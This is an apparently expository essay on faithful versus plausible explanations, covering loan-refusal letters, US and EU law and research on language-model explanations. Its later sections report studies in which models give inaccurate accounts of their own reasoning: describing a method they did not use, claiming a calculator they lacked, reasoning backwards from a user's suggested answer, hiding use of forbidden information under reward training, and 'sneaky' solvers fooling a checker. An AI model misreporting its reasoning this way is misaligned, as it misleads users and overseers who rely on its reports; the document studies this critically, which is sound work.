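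These penalties still require someone to mark pixels or words, and many unwanted reasons have no fixed place in the input. A résumé can reveal an applicant's gender through a first name, a school or a sports club. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalise a model for relying on a concept inside the network:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z, v)^2\right]$$

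Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary training loss, $z$ is the list of numbers the network computes at one of its layers, and $v$ is the direction in $z$ that represents the concept. The attribution $\nu$ measures how much the output changes when $z$ moves along $v$. The network may still represent the applicant's gender, but the score shouldn't depend on it.

Fel and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, so more such photographs could not have taught the model whether to use the bird or the background. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose to its maximum. The method also worked on chest x-rays with a similar flaw. Using an explanation method as a training target can make it less reliable as a check, so developers need to test the trained model another way.

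### Letting the expert choose afterwards

All these methods need an expert to say in advance what the model should or shouldn't use. Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure for cases where nobody can. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train a second model that has to rely on other inputs. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, then give all the models to an expert.

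They first tried it on tiny coloured images that a model could classify perfectly by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Models trained in the ordinary way learned the corner rule every time. With the procedure, the first model learned the corner rule, the second learned the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing because no rule was left.

Comparing equally accurate models makes underspecification visible. An expert who sees only one model with a strange explanation can't tell whether the strangeness is necessary. A second, equally accurate model with a sensible explanation shows that it isn't, at least for the available data. Experts can also still investigate the strange model, which a constraint would have prevented anyone from seeing.

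The order of the models does not indicate which is best. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already ignored the squares and matched the accuracy of a network trained on clean images. By the last round, some models had started using the squares again.

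## Choosing which true reasons to tell the reader

A lender that can't or won't retrain its model still has some choice about what to tell people. It refused our applicant for two true reasons, high savings and no earlier loan, and changing either one would have led to approval. The lender could give the reason the applicant will find easier to believe, or it could give the surprising one and try to correct what the applicant believes about lenders.

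### Fitting the explanation to the reader

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, treat the choice of an explanation as a search for the lowest cost:

$$\min_{e}\; agg\left(penalty_x(e),\; incompatibility_x(e, E)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $e$ is a possible explanation and $E$ is what the reader knows. The penalty measures how poor the explanation is by the usual standards, the incompatibility measures how badly it fits the reader's knowledge, and $agg$ combines the two. For counterfactuals, their method (called KICE) uses

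$$cost(e) = \lVert x - e \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \notin E} (x_i - e_i)^2$$

where $e$ is a changed version of the case that gets a different output. The first term is the total size of the change. The second term adds an extra charge, with weight $\lambda$, for changing anything outside the reader's knowledge. In their example, a patient at risk of diabetes knows about exercise and weight but not about blood sugar. KICE should therefore advise running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kg, even if lowering blood sugar by 0.5 g/L would be a smaller change.

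KICE describes the reader's knowledge as a list of features. That doesn't quite work for our applicant, who knows that savings matter but expects them to have the opposite effect. We can instead list the changes the applicant would expect to help, which are a steady job, an earlier loan and *more* savings. Suppose the applicant is only slightly above the 10,000 limit, so getting below it is a change of squared size 1, while taking out and repaying a loan is a change of squared size 2.

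| Weight λ | Cost of "with lower savings" | Cost of "with an earlier loan" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Savings |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Savings |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Missing loan |

Both reasons are true at every weight, because KICE only considers changes that really would reverse the decision.

The general formula doesn't guarantee this. When the explanation is a simple stand-in for the model, the penalty is the stand-in's disagreement with the model, so a large weight λ on unexpected features can give a false explanation the lowest weighted sum. Suppose the lender's form also asks for income, which the lender's formula ignores, and the applicant thinks that lenders consider only income. A rule about savings or about earlier loans disagrees with the lender in a quarter of cases and uses one feature the applicant doesn't expect, so its weighted sum is 0.25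 + λ. A rule about income disagrees in half of cases but uses no unexpected features, so its weighted sum is 0.5. For any λ above 0.25, the general formula therefore selects "your income is low".

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on three standard datasets. On breast cancer records, with a weight of 6, KICE's changes had an average squared size of 10.74, compared with 8.82 for the closest counterfactual. Unfamiliar features accounted for 1.25 of KICE's total, compared with 7.27 for the closest counterfactual. A stricter method that changed only familiar features needed changes of 22.42 on average and found no counterfactual for 11% of cases.

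The KICE experiments involved no real readers. The researchers represented the reader's knowledge as the set of features in a small decision tree they trained on the same data, and they chose the weights to get interesting results. The experiments show that KICE makes the trade-off it was designed to make, but not that anyone understands or accepts the explanations better. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) also leaves out a study with users, deferring it to future work. It describes a robot that stores what each user already knows and has a language model adjust the level of detail to match.

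Jeyasothy and colleagues also point out that "compatible" can mean two opposite things. A compatible explanation can use the features the reader already has in mind, or it can avoid them to tell the reader something new. Our applicant already thinks that a borrowing record matters and would learn more from an explanation about the savings. The researchers suggest letting users choose how to combine the two terms, so that the reader would at least set the weight.

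### Correcting the reader

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the reader's mistakes. They study robots and other systems that plan a series of actions. They assume that a plan puzzles someone when it isn't the best plan in that person's own picture of the task. The picture includes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. An explanation is a set of corrections to this picture, and the best one is the smallest set that makes the system's plan the cheapest available:

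$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the system's plan, $\hat{M}$ is the person's picture after the corrections $\mathcal{E}$, $C(\pi^*, \hat{M})$ is the plan's cost in that picture, and $C^*_{\hat{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in it. Every correction has to agree with the system's own picture, so the system can leave things out but can't assert anything it represents as false.

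Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the tucking expects three steps and wonders why there are four. The smallest explanation is "moving requires a tucked arm". Once the person knows this, they can see that the three-step plan won't work and that the robot's plan is the shortest that does.

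A program finds this explanation by starting from the person's picture and trying each correction alone, then every pair, and so on, until the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected picture. It gives priority to corrections about actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expected. With ten differences between the two pictures, there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each set it tries. In a simulated world of stacked blocks, two or three corrections out of ten were enough to explain a plan. But in another test with ten differences, the search took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

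The smallest explanation can also stop working later. Fetch must also crouch to move, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch automatically. If the person learns that moving requires crouching, but not that tucking in the arm causes it, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will puzzle them again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a kind of explanation that keeps working whatever other true facts the person learns. For Fetch, it consists of "tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch" and "moving requires crouching".

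The same idea applies to the lender. Suppose the applicant understands the lender's formula, except that they think high savings *add* 1.5 points. They would expect a score of 2.5 and an approval. Telling them "you have had no earlier loan" corrects nothing, because they already knew that and had allowed for it. The refusal makes sense only once they learn that high savings count against them. So a large weight in KICE's formula selects the missing loan, while model reconciliation selects the savings. The missing loan is easier to believe, but it doesn't let the applicant work out why the lender refused.

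### Testing corrections on people

In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations in a mock rescue mission. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its human commander has an old map that doesn't show which paths the damage has blocked or opened.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to use as little information as possible mostly marked the smallest set of changes that made the route the best one. So people can produce minimal explanations, but don't seem to unless asked.

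In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They won 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants said their trust in the robot had grown. They asked for fewer explanations when the robot took the route that looked best on their own map, though they still asked for one about a third of the time.

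Taking the routes people expected nearly tripled the rescue robot's average route cost, from 5.5 to 16. Its best routes needed explanations of 2.5 map changes, while the expected routes needed none. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one map change. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to constrain a model or explain it, though constraining the dementia and cancer models barely reduced their accuracy.

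These studies are weak evidence about the refused applicant. The researchers told the commanders in advance that their map might be wrong, so the commanders had no reason to defend it. An applicant who has believed for years that savers get loans may not give up that belief as easily. The program also knew exactly which map each person had. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends the method to cases where the system has only a probability for each thing the person might believe, but leaves open how to find out what people believe.

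There may also be more than one smallest set of corrections, in which case the explainer can still choose among them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

### How far a correction spreads

A small correction can change more of the reader's beliefs than the explainer intended. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, give the example of Alice, who believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well because he has a way of coping with worry. Alice could resolve the contradiction by deciding that Charlie isn't worried, and keep her other beliefs. If she accepts Bob's explanation instead, she has to weaken her belief that worried people have insomnia, which gives her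 less reason to think that Diana has it.

In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested what people do in such cases. When 62 participants explained a contradiction in their own words, 83% of the classifiable answers implied a change to a general rule rather than a particular fact. When another 60 people read an explanation, the figure was 86%. The second result isn't surprising, because the explanations described exceptions to the rule and the researchers told participants that the source was trustworthy.

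In a third experiment, with 60 people, the researchers replaced each general rule with several specific statements and counted the changes. In two of the three types of problem, one change was enough to remove the contradiction, but people made 2.14 and 2.87 changes on average. The extra changes may have been reasonable, because someone who learns that worried people can sometimes concentrate has a reason to doubt every statement that assumes they can't.

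An applicant who learns that this lender counts savings against people might conclude that lenders in general do, and hide their savings before applying to a lender that rewards saving. Telling the applicant "This lender, unlike most, counts large savings against you" would reduce that risk and make the explanation only slightly longer.

### The incentive to persuade

Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal of AI explanations at all. People explain things to teach, to assign blame, or to persuade someone that a decision was right, among other purposes. Someone who reads an AI system's explanation wants to understand the decision, and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was correct, even if it was. Developers who reward a system for plausible explanations are therefore pursuing a goal that the reader doesn't share. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a mismatch of incentives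 and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

In their film-review example, highlighting "disappointed" instead of "Iran" makes a prejudice look like an innocent mistake about one word. To prevent this, they propose that the classifier first decide from the full text. A separate component then picks a highlight, and the classifier has to give the same answer when it sees only the highlighted words.

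This check rules out highlights that don't support the decision, but it doesn't determine which supporting words to show. In the film-review classifier we used earlier, "Iran" alone is enough for a negative label, and so are "disappointed" and "short" together. Both highlights pass, so a developer who prefers the second can still hide the first.

One reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that every explanation leaves something out. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A lender that printed its entire scoring system would give most applicants more detail than they could follow. Someone has to choose which reasons to include, and it seems reasonable to prefer those the reader can use.

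But this reply only justifies selecting reasons, and Jacovi and Goldberg are concerned with what guides the selection. A doctor might simplify a diagnosis so that the patient takes the right medicine, but a doctor might also leave out any causes that involve a hospital error, which serves the hospital's purpose instead of the patient's.

### When a true reason deceives

Giving a true reason can be deceptive if the explainer knows it will leave the reader with a false belief about what they wanted to know. The same sentence can therefore be honest when given to one applicant and deceptive when given to another.

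Suppose our applicant asks how to get a loan next time, and the lender answers that an earlier loan would have been enough. The applicant borrows a small sum elsewhere, repays it, applies again and is approved with a score of 1.5. They still believe that savings helped them, but the lender answered their question and didn't give them that belief.

Now suppose the applicant asks whether their savings counted in their favour and gets the same answer. They will probably take it as a yes. If they later have a loan on record and give up their steady job, expecting their savings to make up for it, they will score 0.5 and the lender will refuse them again. With small savings they would have scored 2.0. The lender told the truth but avoided the question, and this harmed the applicant.

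Selection can also deceive people without any single letter being misleading. Our formula refuses four of the eight possible applicants, and the lender can give each of them a true reason that leaves out savings:

| Refused applicant | Reason given | Score if that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Job, no loan, high savings | No earlier loan | 1.5 |
| Loan, no job, high savings | No steady job | 1.5 |
| No job, no loan, high savings | No steady job and no earlier loan | 1.5 |
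| No job, no loan, small savings | No steady job | 1.0 |

Every reason in the table passes the test we have used for faithfulness, because changing what it names would have led to approval. But the lender would also have approved the first two applicants if its formula had ignored savings. A journalist who collected thousands of these letters would conclude that the lender doesn't penalise savers, and checking each letter separately wouldn't reveal the mistake.

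The forbidden factor could also be a postcode that stands in for race. To catch this kind of selection, an auditor has to compare the reasons a lender gives across all its refusals with the factors in its formula. The lender should also decide in advance how it will choose reasons, without considering which ones applicants will like.

### Accurate reasons in US law

US law comes close to requiring this kind of selection when lenders refuse credit. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that governs refusal letters, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored and describes how to choose among them. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. They can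 also use a different method if it gives substantially similar results.

We can apply the first method to our applicant. Suppose half of the people who just pass have a job and small savings (a score of 1.0), and the other half have a job, an earlier loan and high savings (1.5). On average, they get 1.0 point for the loan and −0.75 for savings. Our applicant gets 0 and −1.5, which is 1.0 lower for the loan and 0.75 lower for savings. If three quarters of those who just pass have small savings and no earlier loan, the gaps become 0.5 for the loan and 1.125 for savings, so savings replace the loan at the top of the list.

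The order depends on who else applies, but not on what the applicant believes. Both factors are large in either calculation, so a lender would have trouble calling one minor, and the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason. A letter that mentioned only the missing loan because applicants find that reason easier to accept would probably break the rule.

The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, the new rule took effect on 21 July and made three major changes. It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removed liability for neutral-looking practices that happen to harm a protected group. Neither that article nor the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate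 Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the duty to give accurate reasons among the main changes.

The changes may still make accurate reasons less useful. The CFPB has said that refusal notices help prevent and identify discrimination, and help people correct mistakes and improve their credit. An applicant who learns that a postcode counted against them can still try to fix an error. But under the new commentary that the National Law Review quotes, a neutral factor breaks the rule only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or harm people who have it. A strange reason in a letter is rarely enough to prove that intent.

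Colorado has gone further on data. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct errors. This makes it harder for lenders to hide a factor. But a list of data doesn't show which items counted for or against the applicant, and our applicant would see "savings: above 10,000" and assume it had helped.

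### Intelligible reasons in EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. It added that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

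An accurate formula can therefore fail the European test because the reader can't follow it. The one-word reason "savings" would probably fail too, because it omits how savings affected the result, although the US commentary allows lenders to leave that out. The US rule mainly keeps the list of factors truthful, which helps people find errors and discrimination, while the European right protects a person's ability to understand an automated decision well enough to challenge it.

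Each rule requires information that the other lets the lender leave out. "With an earlier loan, you would have been approved" tells the applicant how different data would have changed the result, and might satisfy the European Court, but it doesn't mention the savings. The US rule would require the lender to name the savings, but would let the applicant go on thinking that the savings were too low.

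Neither rule requires the applicant to find the reason believable. A lender could meet both by writing, "We refused you because our formula counts savings above 10,000 against applicants and because you have had no earlier loan. If either of these had been different, we would have approved you." The applicant may still think the formula is absurd, but any complaint would now address the actual reasons for the refusal.

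## Explanations written by language models

The lender can write that letter because it can read its own formula, but nobody can read the billions of adjustable numbers in a language model that way. The model will still explain any of its answers on request, because it writes explanations the same way it writes all its other text, one word or part of a word at a time. The explanation usually sounds sensible, but we can't tell from that whether it describes how the model reached the answer.

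### Why the explanations sound right

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argued that the usual way of training language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. A model first learns from human writing, so it learns to explain things as people do. Developers then train it to produce responses that people rate highly. The raters see only the text, so they may approve of a coherent explanation even if it does not describe the model's computation. Researchers also mostly tested whether people found such explanations convincing.

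Agarwal and colleagues argued this but did not measure the effect. Their argument shows that training doesn't reward faithfulness, but a model could still write faithful explanations if it reached its answers for the reasons people usually give.

In one example, a model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" is plausible. With the options "(A) implausible" and "(B) plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a skilled player could certainly take one. When the two labels swapped places, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but neither mentions the position of the options, which apparently determined the model's answer.

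Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the part of the argument about approval. They gave a small language model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. Its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with the right solution in the book than without it, so it evidently used the book. This almost never appeared in its written reasoning.

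They then used a reward model, a program that scores responses in place of a human judge. It gave correct answers high scores if they didn't mention the book and lower scores if they disclosed its use. Training the language model on these preferences usually increased its reliance on forbidden information, without a matching increase in disclosure. A second task, in which the model had to avoid stereotypes about occupations, gave similar results.

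The researchers designed both tasks so that an honest explanation would lower the model's reward. The results therefore show that approval can make explanations less faithful, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The models wrote fewer misleading explanations when the reward model was given information on whether the answer changed without the forbidden information, which suggests a remedy.

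### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

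The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The part about 6 and 9 resembles one of the two calculations, but neither involves carrying a 1. The researchers also traced how the model computed the sum in this conversation and found the same two calculations, so it hadn't switched to the school method.

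They reached these findings in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement model to imitate the original using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something people can name, such as a number ending in 6.
2. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, to work out what it responded to.
3. For the sum 36 + 59, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.
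4. They changed some of the features inside the original model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

One of these checks used a journal citation instead of a sum. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit.

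Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and it doesn't show what determines which earlier words the original draws on. The original model may therefore also do something closer to carrying digits, in a part of the calculation that the method misses.

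The researchers' explanation for the mismatch fits the argument by Agarwal and colleagues. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever calculations gave the right result. Nothing forced the explanation to match the calculation. The school method is a very coherent explanation, since almost every reader already believes that this is how to add. It is also more useful to a pupil. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about a student who asks for the value of 5! and needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model has memorised 120.

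The school method may be faithful in only one of the two senses in our definition. It misdescribes what the model computed, but it may describe the model's behaviour quite well. Someone who believed it would expect the model to add 47 and 38 correctly, and would probably be right.

### Reasoning backwards from the reader's belief

Models also write out reasoning before they answer, and Lindsey and colleagues examined three examples of this. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and worked it out as it described. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found only signs that it had guessed.

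In the third example, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model wrote different steps that led to the new one. An explanation like this will always fit what the reader already believes about the answer, because the model built it from that belief. The reader might then take the agreement as independent confirmation.

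*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers a possible way to tell in advance which self-descriptions to trust. In one experiment, a single model played 100 characters, making decisions as each one and reporting how it decided. Its reports tended to be more faithful for characters where deciding and reporting relied on similar parts of the model. The effect was small, and the lower end of its confidence interval was barely above zero.

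### When explanations do help

If written explanations only imitated human ones, they would tell us nothing about the particular model that wrote them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides evidence that they tell us something. The researchers scored explanations by how much they improved an observer's predictions about similar questions:

$$gain = \frac{A_{with} - A_{without}}{1 - A_{without}}$$

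$A_{with}$ and $A_{without}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If an explanation raises the share from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third of the possible improvement.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Many of the questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, were about people described by a few facts. For most tasks, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two facts. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the models had some information about themselves that other models lacked.

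But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Many readers would accept the principle as a reason, but the model didn't follow it.

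In the questions about income, explanations were more often misleading when the person's education or occupation changed, and changes of sex or race made little difference. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the facts that mattered most, and were not mainly hiding prejudice. The observers in this study were also language models, so we can't assume that people would benefit as much from the explanations.

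An explanation can leave out something the model used or name something it didn't use, errors that *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls "omission" and "false attribution". In a letter to our refused loan applicant, leaving out the savings would be an omission, and blaming low income would be a false attribution. The study scores a model by averaging its success at avoiding each error, so a model that names every piece of information it received gets 0.5, the same as one that names none.

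### Exam answers with five kinds of support

A reader who can't test the model has to judge its answer from the text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this situation with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and could follow the subjects but usually couldn't solve the problems.

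The study had five groups of 25 people. Everyone saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a fixed payment.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the full reasoning traces, and a third saw short summaries of the traces, written by a second model. For the remaining groups, a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote explanations based on each problem and answer. It was told to argue either that the answer was correct, even if it was wrong, or both for and against it.

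| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted many more of the right ones. They therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as the group that saw arguments for and against did. Even one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative"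 and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The groups were also small. Participants shown arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers 7.3 percentage points less often than those shown the answer alone. If we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about −7 to 21 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The percentages for these two groups fit 24 participants each, not 25. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these results.

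### What people found helpful

After each problem, participants who had seen some kind of explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What people saw | Found it helpful | Accepted the answer if helpful | Accepted the answer if unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for the answer | 83.0% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 59.7% | 50.9% |
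| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 77.3% | 25.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 86.7% | 35.6% |

People gave the highest rating to one-sided explanations by DeepSeek V3, which hadn't produced the answers or seen how R1 reached them. They gave the lowest to R1's reasoning traces, the text it had generated on the way to its answers. Nobody knows how faithful the traces were, so the ratings don't show that people preferred an unfaithful explanation to a faithful one. But V3's explanations could have matched R1's reasoning only by luck or because the two models solve problems in similar ways.

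People who found a trace helpful nearly always accepted the answer, but only 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when people found the trace unhelpful. A muddled trace may be a sign that the model struggled, in which case readers were right to reject the answer. Or people may have called a trace helpful because it had convinced them. In both cases, a developer who used these ratings to choose an explanation format would pick the one-sided case, the kind of persuasion that Jacovi and Goldberg objected to.

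### How useful are arguments against an answer?

Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided explanation to peer review, in which an editor reads arguments for and against a paper before deciding. The comparison works best if the arguments against a wrong answer are stronger than those against a right one. In the published example, the answer was right, and the case against it was mostly a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with no claim that the solution contained any of them. A careful reader might notice the difference, but someone who can't follow the mathematics may only become more doubtful.

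People who said they knew the solution immediately judged 80% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 62% with arguments on both sides. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time did better with arguments on both sides (64% against 47%). People who couldn't solve it did slightly better with the trace (59%) than with both sides (57%). Each figure comes from part of a small group, so these patterns may not replicate, but they suggest that doubt is less useful to someone who already has good grounds for a judgement.

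The results also depend on how many of the answers are right. The researchers made half of them wrong so that they could measure mistaken trust. If 90% had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, readers of the traces would have judged 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for readers of arguments on both sides and 90% for someone who accepted every answer. Arguments against an answer are therefore most valuable when the model is often wrong, or when a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

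### Flaws that readers overlook

Exam problems have right answers, but people also ask language models about matters where they have strong opinions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of the situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

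Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

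People noticed missing steps least often, at 39%. They reported errors in sound reasoning 15.5% of the time, so the real detection rate for missing steps may be lower. The researchers also asked people directly to look for errors, which readers don't normally do.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as those who saw sound reasoning, while those who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge a system by its verdict and pay too little attention to its reasoning.

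That may be true, but it isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who thinks a verdict is right has some reason to expect good verdicts in similar cases, even if the explanation is poor. The study also didn't record what people thought about each situation before they read the reasoning. Some may have already agreed with the verdict and so overlooked the error, while the reasoning may have persuaded others. People did react to flaws they could see, as did the doctors who rejected x-ray classifiers for highlighting the wrong region.

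A missing step is also harder to classify as an error than a contradiction. People often leave out obvious steps, and some participants probably filled in the gap without noticing it. Filling in a gap can be harmless, but it is also how our loan applicant turned the word "savings" into "your savings are too low", which the lender's formula contradicts.

Confident wording may make flaws harder to notice. People reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for cautious wording. Trust was about the same for all three. These averages seem to include sound reasoning, since they are too low to cover only flawed reasoning. Part of the drop may therefore come from people mistakenly reporting fewer errors in sound reasoning.

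Other language models can check the reasoning, but they have the same weakness. Park and colleagues tested six models, which found 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Asking specifically about missing steps raised the detection rate to 90% in one test, but the checker also flagged half of the sound explanations. Missing steps were the most common flaw in a separate sample of unaltered model-written explanations.

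### Readable reasoning and accurate answers

If people and models both overlook flaws, developers could try to train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) studied this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* and found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check.

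They therefore trained a small model to judge solutions, along with a "helpful" solver and a "sneaky" one. The helpful solver earned rewards for correct solutions that the judge accepted, and the sneaky solver for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training progressed, people with little time became better at checking the helpful solver's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky solver's. Training for legibility also made the helpful solver less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers.

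A solution that is easy to check may still be unfaithful. Anyone can check the school method for 36 + 59 line by line and confirm that the answer is 95, even though the model seems to have found it another way. In mathematics this may not matter, because the written steps prove the answer however the model reached it. A letter explaining a loan refusal is different, because it is correct only if it describes the lender's policy accurately, and a reader can't tell from the letter alone whether the lender's formula uses income.

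Researchers have more recently questioned whether readable reasoning helps models at all. Palod and colleagues cite several papers, mostly by members of their own group, which report that a reasoning trace can help a model reach the right answer without meaning anything to a reader, and that correct traces are only loosely connected to correct answers. If accuracy doesn't depend on readable traces, training for accuracy alone does nothing to keep them readable. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

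Readers would lose useful information if models' reasoning traces became unreadable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeated its prediction test with reasoning traces in place of the explanations that models write for users, and again found that observers predicted a model's answers better after reading them. The traces therefore contained some true information about how the model behaves, even if they didn't describe every step of its computation.
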